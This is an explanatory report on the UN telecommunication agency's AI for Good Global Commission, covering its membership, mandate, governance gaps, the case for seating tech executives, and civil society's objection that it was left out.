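# Tech executives and heads of state on the AI for Good Global Commission

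## What the Commission is, who sits on it and what it can do

The AI for Good Global Commission is an advisory group on artificial intelligence that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, launched in Geneva in July 2026. It began with 44 members, called commissioners. More than half come from companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The others include three presidents, five government ministers and the heads of several international organisations. Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, co-chair the Commission. It can make recommendations and call on others to act, but it cannot make binding rules.

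Supporters of including executives want the people who build AI to talk directly with the people who govern. Some critics object that civil society and researchers have hardly any seats, and some fear that companies will shape the rules meant for them. Others doubt that a group without powers will change much, whoever sits on it. The Commission had met only once by July 2026, so most of the evidence about its likely effects comes from older bodies that included both company executives and public officials.

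### The ITU and the two models of governance

The ITU dates from 1865 and has 194 member states. It coordinates the worldwide use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and it sets technical standards so that networks in different countries can connect. More than 1,000 companies, universities, civil society groups and other organisations also belong to it, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). They contribute to technical work, but the member states hold the power. Every four years the states meet in a plenipotentiary conference, the agency's highest decision-making body, where they elect the secretary-general and decide what the agency will work on. Between conferences, a Council of 48 member states governs the ITU.

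This arrangement is multilateral, meaning that governments decide among themselves, each speaking for its state. In a multistakeholder body, governments participate alongside companies, researchers, technical experts and civil society (non-profit groups independent of governments and companies, such as rights, consumer and labour organisations). The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process that began with summits in 2003 and 2005, made multistakeholder participation a principle of internet governance, and multistakeholder institutions still manage the internet's names and addresses.

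The limits of multilateral authority are still disputed within the ITU itself. Ahead of the plenipotentiary conference of November 2026, some proposals would have given the agency a larger role in internet identifiers and domain name system security, and others would have reopened negotiations on its telecommunications treaty. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, opposed both sets of proposals, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

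The Commission is a hybrid of the two models. A multilateral agency set it up and provides its staff, but its membership is multistakeholder, and the published list is of named people rather than national delegations. Most of the ITU's 194 member states therefore have nobody on it. By contrast, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva two days before the Commission first met, gives "every country a seat at the table," according to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, quoted in the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

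### The launch

AI for Good is the ITU's programme for promoting useful applications of AI, centred on an annual summit in Geneva that started in 2017. The Commission grew out of that programme. Axios first reported it on 1 July 2026 in *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), which described an attempt to connect the executives who build advanced AI with politicians from around the world. The ITU issued a press release on 2 July. Benioff told Axios that the group would bring together "the people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy, and represent communities."

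The Commission first met on 8 July, during the summit. The summit was part of Digital Week, a group of events that the ITU and its partners held in Geneva. The Global Dialogue ran on 6 and 7 July, the summit from 7 to 10 July, and the WSIS Forum, a yearly gathering on digital development, from 6 to 10 July. At the launch, Kagame said the Commission's success would depend on cooperation between the public and private sectors, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a report from the Kigali newspaper The New Times.

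### The 44 founding members

The technology site IT Edge News published the launch announcement with a numbered list of all the founding members and their titles. The following count groups them by the organisation each leads or works for.

| Group | Who | Seats | Share of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and investment funds | Accenture, Adecco, Amazon, Anthropic, ArcelorMittal, Bel, Bharti Enterprises, Cohere, FedEx, Fusion Fund, FYI.AI, Google, Grab, London Stock Exchange Group, Microsoft, MTN, Nvidia, Orange, Pfizer, Qualcomm, Reliance, Roche, Sakana AI, Salesforce, Social Capital, Vodafone, ZTE | 27 | 61% |
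| Industry association | GSMA (mobile network operators) | 1 | 2% |
| Non-profits | The B Team, Human Technology Foundation | 2 | 5% |
| Presidents | Rwanda, Estonia, Iceland | 3 | 7% |
| Ministers | Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore, Togo | 5 | 11% |
| African Union | Commissioner for Infrastructure and Energy | 1 | 2% |
| UN and other international organisations | ITU, UN Development Programme, UNESCO, World Intellectual Property Organization, World Trade Organization | 5 | 11% |

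National governments hold eight of the Commission's 44 seats, or 18%. Together with the African Union and the international organisations, they give the public side 14 seats, a little under a third.

A few placements are debatable. The musician will.i.am is also an ITU goodwill ambassador, but he is listed as founder and chief executive of FYI.AI, so he counts as a company member. Jesper Brodin, one of the two non-profit members, chairs The B Team, whose leaders come largely from business, and advises the IKEA Foundation. He used to run IKEA's largest retail group. The other, Father Eric Salobir, is president of the Human Technology Foundation and an expert to the Holy See. Counting Brodin and the GSMA as business would raise the business share from 61% to 66%, and companies make up at least half of the members under any plausible sorting.

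Nobody on the list holds a seat for a university, a trade union, or a consumer or human rights organisation. On 9 July, more than 45 organisations and experts published an open letter asking for such seats, according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026).

#### The companies

Only some of the business members are tech executives. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and the Japanese firm Sakana AI develop AI models, and Nvidia and Qualcomm design chips. Bharti, MTN, Orange, Reliance and Vodafone run mobile networks, directly or through subsidiaries, and ZTE makes equipment for them. These six companies belong to the ITU's traditional clientele, and the GSMA brings the number of telecommunications seats to seven. Many of the remaining companies mainly buy and use AI. They include the steelmaker ArcelorMittal, the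 cheese maker Bel, the drug makers Pfizer and Roche, the parcel carrier FedEx and the temporary staffing firm Adecco.

The companies' representatives differ in rank. Of the 27 business members, 17 are chief executives, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Aidan Gomez of Cohere. Microsoft's member is Brad Smith, its vice chair and president. Anthropic's is Jack Clark, a co-founder and its head of public benefit, and Google's is James Manyika, president for research, labs, technology and society. All three are senior, and Smith and Clark have long spoken for their companies on public policy, but none of them runs his company. Huang or Jassy could promise on his own authority what his company will build or spend, while Clark or Manyika would need someone else's backing.

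#### The governments

Kagame is the only head of state on the Commission who governs. He has been president of Rwanda since 2000 and holds executive power, appointing the prime minister and directing the government. Estonia and Iceland are parliamentary republics, run by a prime minister and cabinet. Estonia's president, who at the launch was Alar Karis, is not popularly elected and has mostly representative duties. Iceland's president, Halla Tómasdóttir, is popularly elected and can force a referendum on a bill by refusing to sign it, but ministers exercise the executive powers that the constitution assigns to her office. Neither Karis nor Tómasdóttir could commit a government to an AI policy at a meeting in Geneva, but they can bring the Commission attention and prestige and argue for its proposals at home.

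The five ministers are better placed to act, because digital policy is their job. Zhaslan Madiyev is Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister and minister of artificial intelligence and digital development. Josephine Teo is the digital minister in Singapore, Bosun Tijani in Nigeria, Emma Theofelus in Namibia and Cina Lawson in Togo. Including Kagame, six commissioners (14% of the total) hold executive office in a national government. The launch announcement refers to "Heads of State and Government", but the list includes no serving prime minister.

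Africa is unusually well represented on the Commission. *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission* (Whitehead, 2026) reports eight African seats, which matches the membership list if people are counted by nationality as well as by office. Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo have a seat each, and make up half of the eight national governments on the Commission. The African Union and the South African telecom operator MTN also have one each. The other two seats belong to Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the Nigerian head of the World Trade Organization, and Khaled El-Enany, the Egyptian head of UNESCO.

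#### Who is missing

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, have no seats on the Commission. Neither do the governments of the United States and China, although twelve of the 27 companies and funds are headquartered in the United States and one, ZTE, in China. None of the eight governments on the Commission belongs to the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies, and none is in the Americas. The states that host most of the world's AI development, and would have to write and enforce any rules for it, are mostly not members.

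The launch announcement contains no explanation for any of this, and it is unclear whether OpenAI, Meta or the two governments turned down an invitation or were never invited.

On 1 July, Axios reported that policymakers from countries including Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Singapore and Nigeria would join the Commission. The published list has no Saudi member but includes one from Togo, which Axios did not mention. The difference may reflect a late change or a mistake. The Commission's home page carries a notice that new commissioners will join, but press coverage up to early December 2026 does not mention any additions.

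### What the Commission is for

The AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview* gives the fullest statement of the group's purpose, which is to find practical ways to strengthen trust in AI, support responsible innovation and enhance human capability. The Commission is to examine what large language models (the systems behind chatbots) can and cannot do, access to infrastructure and to reliable data in many languages, and whether workforces are ready. It is also to consider how governments can balance rapid innovation against transparency and accountability, how societies should respond when AI causes harm, and how heavy reliance on generative AI might affect judgment and learning, especially among the young. Another subject is how the concentration of computing power and data affects the development of AI, a question in which Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have an obvious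 commercial interest.

*About the Commission*, on the AI for Good Global Commission's website, sums up the group's method as convening, examining and advocating.

The Commission meets once a year, at the summit. The commissioners are busy, so most of the work between meetings will probably fall to the ITU, which acts as secretariat. If the ITU drafts the Commission's papers, it will have considerable say in what the commissioners discuss.

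The Commission plans to examine how people, data, applications and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) fit together, from a system's development to its use. It plans to draw on international statistics, scientific research and experience with earlier technologies, such as the policies governments tried for social media. It presents this work as a complement to two other UN initiatives, the Global Dialogue and a 40-member Scientific Panel that assesses the evidence on AI.

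Any influence the Commission has would show in its advocacy. It intends to issue "calls to action", which it defines as short statements of shared priorities coupled with concrete initiatives. The statements would require little of the signatories, but the initiatives could require more, for example if a company promised computing power to universities in poorer countries or a minister promised to change a procurement rule.

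Three focus areas give the work its shape:

- AI Trust covers responsible development, including what level of intervention is appropriate and who should intervene. This is the area closest to regulation.
- AI Access covers infrastructure and skills, with particular attention to developing countries. The ITU puts the number of people still offline at 2.2 billion.
- AI Impact covers the choice of global problems that AI could best help with, and the "public-private commitments" needed to speed up solutions.

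Under AI Trust, the Commission examines "the appropriate level" of intervention, a phrase broad enough that it could recommend either more regulation or less. Its mandate also includes considering innovation and economic resilience. The Commission intends to revisit its focus areas as AI changes.

The Commission has no legal authority. The Office of the President of Iceland described its task as addressing technical, social and economic issues and making policy recommendations (*No one country or actor can govern artificial intelligence*, 2026). Its recommendations do not bind the ITU's member states, and nothing in the *Strategic Overview* obliges the commissioners' own companies or governments to follow them. A proposal could become an ITU decision only if member states took it up in the Council or at a plenipotentiary conference, and law only if a legislature passed it. The Commission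 is modelled on the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, an earlier advisory body that the ITU ran with UNESCO from 2010 to 2025.

An earlier copy of the website's *About the Commission* page listed government, business, civil society and international institutions as the groups whose leaders the Commission brings together. A later copy omits civil society and adds the notice about new commissioners, which had appeared by 9 July, when the Icelandic president's office reproduced it. The shorter list describes the founding commissioners more accurately, so the change may be only a correction, but it is odd given a promise to widen the range of stakeholders.

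### Leadership, rules and money

Kagame and Benioff serve "an initial term" as co-chairs, according to Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'*, which implies that others will follow them. The vice-chair is Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the ITU's secretary-general, and the *Strategic Overview* makes that position permanent. Like the Commission as a whole, the co-chairs are a mix of politician and executive, with equal rank. The ITU provides continuity, since it supplies both the vice-chair and the staff.

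The *Strategic Overview*, the Commission's main public description of itself, explains little about how the Commission governs itself. It does not say who drew up the list of 44, what criteria they used, or whether anyone could apply. It sets no length of service for ordinary commissioners. The Commission plans to issue joint statements, but the document contains no voting rule or procedure for recording disagreement. Requiring every commissioner to agree would let one company or minister strike out a sentence, while allowing the chairs to speak for the group could put members' names on statements they would not have signed. The document also does not say whether commissioners act in a personal capacity or on behalf of their organisations. Other documents may contain these rules.

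The Commission's funding is similarly unclear. The *Strategic Overview* promises secretariat support from the ITU but gives no budget or source of funds. Bogdan-Martin's report to the ITU Council of 30 March, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), covers all of the agency's AI activities, and its Arabic edition records a request for additional funding to support them, without singling out the Commission. The ITU's *From principles to practice* (2026) lists more than 50 UN partners and the Swiss Confederation as co-organisers of the summit where the commissioners meet. It does not break down who paid for what, so it does not show whether companies with a seat on the Commission also helped to finance the event.

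### The first meeting and the months after it

Benioff told Axios that the group would use the 8 July meeting to look for areas where it was unusually well placed to act together. He named AI infrastructure, trust and safety, and faster use of AI in health, education, food security and disaster response. The New Times, in an article that allAfrica carried on 7 July, expected the commissioners to discuss priorities including international cooperation and wider access to AI.

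The ITU reported the outcome two days later in a single sentence of its closing press release, saying that commissioners had "called for urgent action on trust, equitable access, and real-world AI solutions". These are the three focus areas in slightly different words. The ITU mentioned no adopted text, named initiative, sum of money or deadline.

The same press release lists the Commission's achievement as having met and called for action. One should not expect much more from a first meeting of 44 people, many of whom had probably never met in person. Other parts of the ITU's work had more definite results to report. An advisory body on the resilience of submarine cables adopted its final report that week, with recommendations. A coalition that raises pledges for internet access passed its target of 100 billion US dollars. The AI for Good programme announced a focus group that will work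 on digital identity and trustworthy behaviour for AI agents.

The Commission could next have strengthened its position at the plenipotentiary conference, held in Doha over three weeks in November 2026. Of the ITU's member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, which record the conference's decisions. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, reported that their agreed priorities for AI were to promote its secure and interoperable use, support international standards and best practices, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from it. The last of these overlaps with the Commission's work on access, but Gibson did not mention the Commission among the outcomes. The Final Acts may still refer to it, but the provisional text, which went online on 27 November, was available only to authorised ITU users, as CircleID noted.

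Member states at the conference re-elected Bogdan-Martin as secretary-general for a second four-year term, with 164 of the 173 votes cast, Pham reports in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. She will therefore stay on as the Commission's permanent vice-chair for several more of its annual meetings. The next is due at the 2027 summit, and coverage up to early December 2026 shows no call to action from the Commission in the meantime.

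## The argument for giving company executives a seat

The Commission's leaders argue that governments and companies need each other. At the launch, Kagame said that "neither public sector nor private sector alone" would deliver what people expect of AI, according to allAfrica's *Success of New Commission On AI Depends On Public, Private Cooperation* (2026). Benioff, who shared the stage, thought that only a multistakeholder dialogue could produce enough common understanding to move forward. According to the Office of the President of Iceland, President Halla Tómasdóttir told the summit, "No single country can govern this technology alone. No company can earn trust alone."

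AI services cross borders, so one country's rules address only part of the problem. A company can publish extensively about the safety of its products and still fail to convince people, because it is assessing its own work.

A public body can cooperate with companies by consulting them, making them members, or asking one of their executives to help run it. Supporters of the Commission's design point to companies' knowledge, their resources, the promises they might make in public, and the access that ministers gain to them. These four reasons do not all justify the same degree of participation.

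### Knowledge

Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission to expand access* (2026), the official launch release, attributes the Commission's "unique position" to its mix of members. The case for including AI developers is that they learn about a system early. They test it before release and then see how customers use it and where it fails, while a ministry usually first encounters it at release or later.

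Companies that only use AI know different things from those that build it. Adecco, a staffing firm, can see which temporary jobs its clients have stopped filling, and Pfizer, a drug maker, can tell whether AI has shortened any stage of drug development. That is a reason to have both companies on the Commission if it wants to know how AI works in practice.

Some public officials make a similar argument. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, told a UN meeting to launch the Global Dialogue that governments must "crowd in diverse expertise" to understand the risks of AI (Teo (2025), in *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo at the High-Level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*). The GSMA, the mobile operators' association whose director-general is a commissioner, holds that AI is too fast and complex for any single organisation, public or private, to manage its risks.

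The ITU's secretary-general said that the future of AI "needs builders", but she did not mean only executives. In *Together for AI for Good*, her keynote on the day the Commission first met, Bogdan-Martin (2026) asked the audience to imagine two pregnant women who consult a chatbot about swollen legs. The chatbot would probably tell the woman who writes in English that she might have pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy from which over 70,000 women die each year. It might tell the woman who writes in Kiswahili not to worry, because AI systems often perform worse in languages with little training data. Her example of a builder was Israel Adegoke, a young engineer in Lagos who made a Kiswahili speech recognition system that runs offline on cheap devices. Someone like Adegoke may notice such a failure before the developer's chief executive does, so the argument from knowledge favours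 including a wide range of experts, not only executives.

On its own, this argument justifies only consultation. Governments already get expertise through hearings, written evidence and technical tests without making the witnesses members. A defender could reasonably answer that members of a standing body can respond to follow-up questions and speak while the group is still deciding what to ask, whereas written submissions tend to arrive after the questions are fixed. That advantage matters less in a group of 44 that meets once a year. A company's safety researchers would also often make better witnesses than its chief executive.

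### Resources

A report can pass on knowledge, but a country without data centres needs somebody to build them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power, and the Commission also includes chip designers, mobile operators and two investment funds. According to Axios, the Commission's best chance of success lay in getting AI to people who are still offline. They need networks, which the operators on the Commission know how to build.

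Jane Munga, a fellow in the Africa programme of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former adviser to the Kenyan government, has made this case in the most detail. In *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, Munga (2026) observes that Africa has the largest contingent of policymakers on the Commission, made up of Kagame, three digital ministers and an African Union official. They serve alongside the heads of MTN, which is African-owned, and of Vodafone and Orange, which have large operations on the continent.

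Munga sees a chance for the African members to coordinate and shape the Commission's agenda around priorities the continent has already agreed on. The African Union's AI strategy singles out agriculture, health, education and climate change. The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence lists what countries need in order to use AI at scale, including talent, data, computing power and investment.

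The shortages she describes are severe. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but under 1% of its data-centre capacity, and only 5% of the continent's AI specialists can get the computing power they need. Ralph Mupita, MTN's chief executive and now a commissioner, has put the data-centre share at less than 2%, according to MTN Group.

The gaps in internet access and electricity are more basic. Only 36% of people in Africa use the internet, and 53% of people in sub-Saharan Africa have electricity. Munga treats connectivity and power as preconditions for everything else. Mupita likewise put electricity first among six areas for action, citing an International Energy Agency estimate that Africa needs more than US$200 billion of investment a year to meet its 2030 energy and climate goals.

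The Africa Declaration set out a 60 billion dollar Africa AI Fund, but the money had not arrived by late July 2026. The African Development Bank puts the continent's yearly shortfall in infrastructure finance at 68 to 100 billion dollars. Even if fully funded, the AI fund would be a one-time sum smaller than a single year's shortfall.

Munga thinks the Commission's private members could help raise private equity and blended finance, in which public or charitable money takes on part of the risk so that private investors will fund projects they would otherwise refuse. For example, a development bank might guarantee part of the loan for a data centre in Lagos. A cloud company could sign a long lease on some of the capacity, and other investors might then lend the rest because the income looked secure. The government would have to supply permits and reliable power. No single party could complete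 such a deal, which illustrates why Kagame wants both sectors involved.

Munga also hopes the companies will contribute more than finance. African economies cannot provide formal jobs for all their talented young people, and she expects the private members to be particularly helpful in creating markets for what young developers build. For the public side of the work, she suggests that the Commission develop practical responses to the risks and opportunities that the UN's Scientific Panel lists each year. The General Assembly resolution that created the panel already encourages UN agencies, including the ITU, to use its findings when they help countries build skills and institutions.

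Munga warns that the spread of AI relies on the same firms and infrastructure that concentrated it in a few countries, and could reproduce that concentration. It could also leave Africans dependent on models that exclude their languages. She does not assume that more investment will make Africa more independent. A foreign cloud company that pays for a data centre in Nairobi, for example, may keep owning it and setting the prices. So her case for the Commission is strongest if African governments arrive with their own priorities and bargain over them.

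Companies on the Commission have already done work of this kind together. In an article that the ITU published, the Chinese equipment maker ZTE describes setting up 128 solar-powered network sites in rural Liberia with Orange's local subsidiary, and expects more than 580,000 subscribers to benefit. Both firms now have a commissioner, but they built the Liberian sites without one. ZTE was already working with the ITU through Partner2Connect, the agency's coalition for internet-access pledges.

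A company's resources can justify giving its executive a seat, because governments need to negotiate with someone who can make commitments on the company's behalf. This argument applies only to companies that contribute something, and it is much stronger for decisions about infrastructure than for decisions about regulation. The *Strategic Overview* of the AI for Good Global Commission does not make membership conditional on any contribution.

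### Commitment

Paul Kagame has said that the objective "isn't just to have a conversation" and that whatever the commissioners agree must lead to practical results, according to his website. To that end, the AI for Good Global Commission intends to forge "public-private commitments". The leaders have said less about why executives would keep these commitments, but a defender could point to public scrutiny. If the head of a company stands beside a president and promises to train 100,000 teachers within a year, journalists, shareholders and the president can all ask about it at the next summit. They would have much less to ask about if the company had only published an unsigned policy paper.

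This works only if the promise is specific and public, the person making it has the authority to keep it, and somebody checks that it is kept. The commissioners' first call, for urgent action on trust and access, meets hardly any of these conditions, so nobody could show that a company had broken it.

Of the four arguments, this one best supports full membership, because an executive who only gives evidence as a witness has not agreed to anything. It is also the most plausible reason for having a business co-chair. Benioff would share the embarrassment if his fellow executives failed to do what they agreed to, and he can press them as a peer, which a UN official cannot.

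He may also have helped recruit them. Teo congratulated both co-chairs and Bogdan-Martin on "putting together this remarkable group of people" (Teo (2026), in *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Response*), although the ITU invited Teo herself, according to her ministry's statement, *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to Geneva, Switzerland* (MDDI, 2026). But an executive could recruit others and press them for pledges without chairing the group. A co-chair normally also influences the agenda and speaks for the members, and skill at getting pledges does not by itself justify giving an executive that role.

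### Access

A minister from a small state buying AI services usually negotiates with one large supplier at a time. The minister, unlike the supplier, does not know what other customers pay. The supplier can also be far larger, as with Amazon, whose yearly sales are many times Togo's national income. On the Commission, Togo's minister can meet Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the same week, along with ministers who have already bought from them.

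Teo explained this attraction when Bogdan-Martin asked what she wanted from the Commission. Teo believes it can do things that individual countries would find very difficult. She hoped members would share their experience of using AI well. She also asked for guidance on how countries can keep some autonomy over "who we buy from, what we buy, and on what terms". Finally, she asked for help making AI use durable, because individual projects would not be enough.

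Singapore is a wealthy state with a developed AI programme, and can probably reach large companies without the commission. Teo credited industry partners with helping Singaporeans learn to use AI tools, and said the country needs partners for harder tasks, such as doubling or tripling the number of aircraft it can handle. Namibia and Togo are likely to gain more from an introduction to these companies. But only the few governments with a seat benefit, unless they pass on what they learn.

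Teo's request for advice on buying is a little awkward because the group includes so many sellers. Amazon has no reason to help Namibia get a better price from Amazon, though Microsoft may have one. The ministers might learn more by comparing contracts with one another, which they could do without executives present.

Access justifies regular meetings that executives attend, perhaps as guests. The best argument for making them members is practical: busy people are more likely to attend in person if they belong to a body, and to send a deputy if they are only invited. That may well be true, and it is a reason to offer membership as an incentive, but it does not show that companies are entitled to a say in what the group recommends.

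### What other executives say about joining

Few of the other executives appear to have explained publicly why they joined, but Mupita has. In a statement from MTN Group (2026), he called the appointment an honour and said that AI could advance health, education, food security and industrial productivity, provided that it is "safe, ethical and globally inclusive". In the same statement, MTN says it aims to "leverage AI for growth", with a target of 30 billion rand (roughly 2 billion US dollars) in value-creation opportunities over three to five years. These aims need not conflict, because the Commission wants more Africans online and a mobile operator earns more when they are.

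The Commission's own profiles of its members add little. *Commissioner — Anthony Tan* describes the head of Grab, a Southeast Asian app for rides, deliveries and payments, as determined that AI should not become a luxury for the few. *Commissioner — Jack Clark* gives no motive, but it does show why a minister might want his opinion. Clark was policy director at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and he writes an AI newsletter with more than 100,000 readers.

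### From some seats to most of them

These are good reasons to have some executives on the Commission, but they do not justify giving companies 27 of its 44 seats. A few well-chosen executives could convey what the industry knows, and ministers would find it easier to talk to them in a smaller group.

A defender's best argument is that the Commission exists to collect commitments, and only a company can commit its own resources. Microsoft cannot promise Nvidia's chips, nor Vodafone MTN's network, so a body that wants many pledges needs many companies. These companies also have different interests, since several compete with one another and some, such as FedEx and Bel, buy the technology that others on the list sell. Governments, meanwhile, can all take part in the Global Dialogue. Since the Commission cannot bind anyone, a business majority cannot impose rules on a state that disagrees.

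This reply works fairly well for infrastructure and joint projects, where each additional company contributes something of its own, but badly for AI Trust, the focus area closest to regulation. Pledges of computing power do not help decide how strictly governments should regulate AI, and the balance of opinion among members could well affect the wording of a joint statement. The commission's lack of binding powers is also a weak defence, because supporters want its recommendations to have influence. A defender could address this by keeping the large business membership for infrastructure and projects and giving the work on trust to a smaller group in which companies are a minority.

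## The objection that civil society and researchers were left out

In July 2026, 37 organisations and 11 individuals signed an open letter to the ITU. They wanted civil society and university researchers to take part alongside governments and industry, which they called "indispensable participants". They did not ask any company to leave.

### What the signatories asked for

Most signatories of ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* work on digital rights, press freedom or the effects of technology on particular groups. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data; the Committee to Protect Journalists; and the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children online. Many others are based in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, such as KICTANet in Kenya and Digital Rights Nepal. The Global Network Initiative, which also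 signed, has technology companies among its members.

The signatories appeal mainly to the ITU's own history. They say WSIS recognised that governments and companies could not resolve the problems of digital technology alone, and gave civil society, academics and technical experts a role because each brings different knowledge and a different source of legitimacy. The ITU has helped maintain that tradition for more than twenty years, and the signatories find it "difficult to reconcile" with a commission that has so few civil society members.

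The signatories also cite the principles of NETmundial, a 2014 meeting in São Paulo on the future of internet governance. By their account, these principles call for "meaningful and accountable participation" by governments, companies, civil society, technical experts, academics and users. The signatories take this to require that people with different interests not only have seats but can also argue openly and challenge one another's assumptions.

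Neither WSIS nor NETmundial obliges the ITU to include civil society or researchers on the Commission. Both dealt with the internet, and the NETmundial principles let each group take part according to its "respective roles and responsibilities", so a defender of the Commission could argue that presidents and chief executives belong in one forum and campaigners in another. But the Commission calls itself a "high-level multistakeholder group" on its website, and critics can hold it to that description without proving that the WSIS principles extend to AI.

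The signatories mainly argue that states and companies alone cannot shape AI governance. AI affects privacy, children's rights, working conditions and the environment, and they consider civil society and academics especially well placed to speak on these issues. Governments' statements at the Global Dialogue that week give the argument some support. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), the statements by Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China (a bloc of developing countries) did not mention human rights, while those by the EU, Australia and Uruguay did. The Commission's "About" page does not mention human rights either. A government that cares about rights may still leave the phrase out of a short speech, but a rights group on the Commission would at least have noticed the omission.

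The signatories ask for independent civil society and academic participation within the Commission, and for a standing mechanism through which civil society can inform its work. They also ask the ITU to explain how the Commission relates to the Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel and other UN initiatives.

They do not propose a number of seats for new participants or a way to choose them, but they want newcomers to help set priorities, because organisers too often invite such groups "to comment after priorities have already been established". To some extent this has already happened, since the Commission's website listed its three focus areas by 30 June, eight days before the commissioners first met. The Commission does plan to revisit them. New seats would not necessarily end the companies' majority. If the ITU added nine members from civil society and universities, companies would still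 hold 27 of 53 seats.

A permanent channel for outside input might matter more, since the Commission meets only once a year. Civil society groups could, for example, comment on drafts or submit evidence before the commissioners agree on a call to action.

The request for clarity is partly about staff time and travel budgets. In May and June 2027, a small organisation may have to choose among the second Global Dialogue in New York, the next AI for Good summit in Geneva on 21 to 24 June, and a separate Geneva AI summit that the ITU expects just before or after the AI for Good summit. The AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview* leaves open whether the Commission will act on the Scientific Panel's findings or report to the Dialogue.

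### Who notices failures first

Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert at the London School of Economics, signed the letter. She explained her support by telling Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, that groups working on the ground, often with marginalised people, are "quickest to hear the voices of those who are affected" by AI. Secretary-General António Guterres also proposed Livingstone for the UN's Scientific Panel on AI (IISD, *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*).

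Speed matters because formal evidence tends to arrive late. Days before the summit, the Scientific Panel warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act, Stokel-Walker reports. A helpline for women harassed with faked images would probably hear about a new tool from its callers long before anyone published a study of it. Rights advocates who met in Geneva on 8 July similarly urged policymakers to use existing records of harm instead of waiting for scientific consensus, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Another session that day covered a weakness in models' safeguards, which users can get round much more easily in languages with little training data.

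Livingstone's claim is plausible, but campaigners hear from the people who come to them, who may not be typical, and a developer with millions of usage records could spot some faults sooner. An annual meeting is also poorly suited to early warnings. If a charity learns in September that a chatbot is giving dangerous advice, it needs to tell somebody that month. Her argument therefore supports a standing mechanism for reporting problems more strongly than it supports a seat, although a seat would also give campaigners the chance to contradict a company in front of ministers.

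### How far the membership bears out the complaint

The signatories criticize an "apparent absence of meaningful" civil society and academic representation in one passage, and civil society's "limited presence" in another. "Limited presence" is more accurate for civil society, because Jesper Brodin and Father Eric Salobir come from non-profits. Rights groups, trade unions and universities have no seats.

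Some members of the Commission know AI research well. Aidan Gomez of Cohere co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and James Manyika's job at Google covers research. Both can probably explain the technology as well as most professors. But each works for a company that sells AI products, and a university researcher could criticise those products at less personal risk.

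The UN has mixed these groups before. An earlier UN advisory body on AI included officers of Microsoft and Sony, several professors, and Nighat Dad, the head of the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, according to the United Nations. Her organisation later signed the letter about the Commission. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and universities on the Scientific Panel. Those bodies recruited experts, whereas the Commission recruits leaders, but rights groups, trade unions and universities also have leaders it could recruit.

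The AI for Good Global Commission removed "civil society" from its "About" page but kept "multistakeholder". It made the change between 30 June 2026, the day before the first press report, and 19 August. The notice about new commissioners was online by 9 July, the day ECNL announced the letter, so the dates do not establish that the ITU added it in response. The page contains no explanation for either change.

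As of early December 2026, the ITU did not appear to have replied publicly to the letter. It did not mention the letter in its closing press release of 10 July. The signatories had offered to meet Bogdan-Martin in Geneva that week, and she may have answered them privately. In an ITU release of 8 July, she had described the week as a way of connecting policy discussions to "consultations with civil society", though the signatories had asked for "more than consultation".

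### Who could speak at the AI summits

Similar disputes have arisen over the government-hosted AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Bletchley had about 100 participants, few of them from civil society. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Paris organisers included several kinds of stakeholder in a steering committee and working groups but restricted access to the main summit.

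The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was far more open. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that it recorded 600,000 participants and was the first summit people could attend without an invitation. The Indian government set up working groups beforehand and accredited events run by outside organisations. The main programme also included civil society sessions. Hickok and colleagues, whose side event drew more than 400 people, credit India with creating more room for groups from developing countries.

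Despite this openness, the organisers did not let civil society attend on the day the prime minister spoke, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, likewise objected that civil society had no access to the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of large technology companies were there. She was speaking on a panel in the last session of the last day, in what Alanoca and Okolo call "a far-off room".

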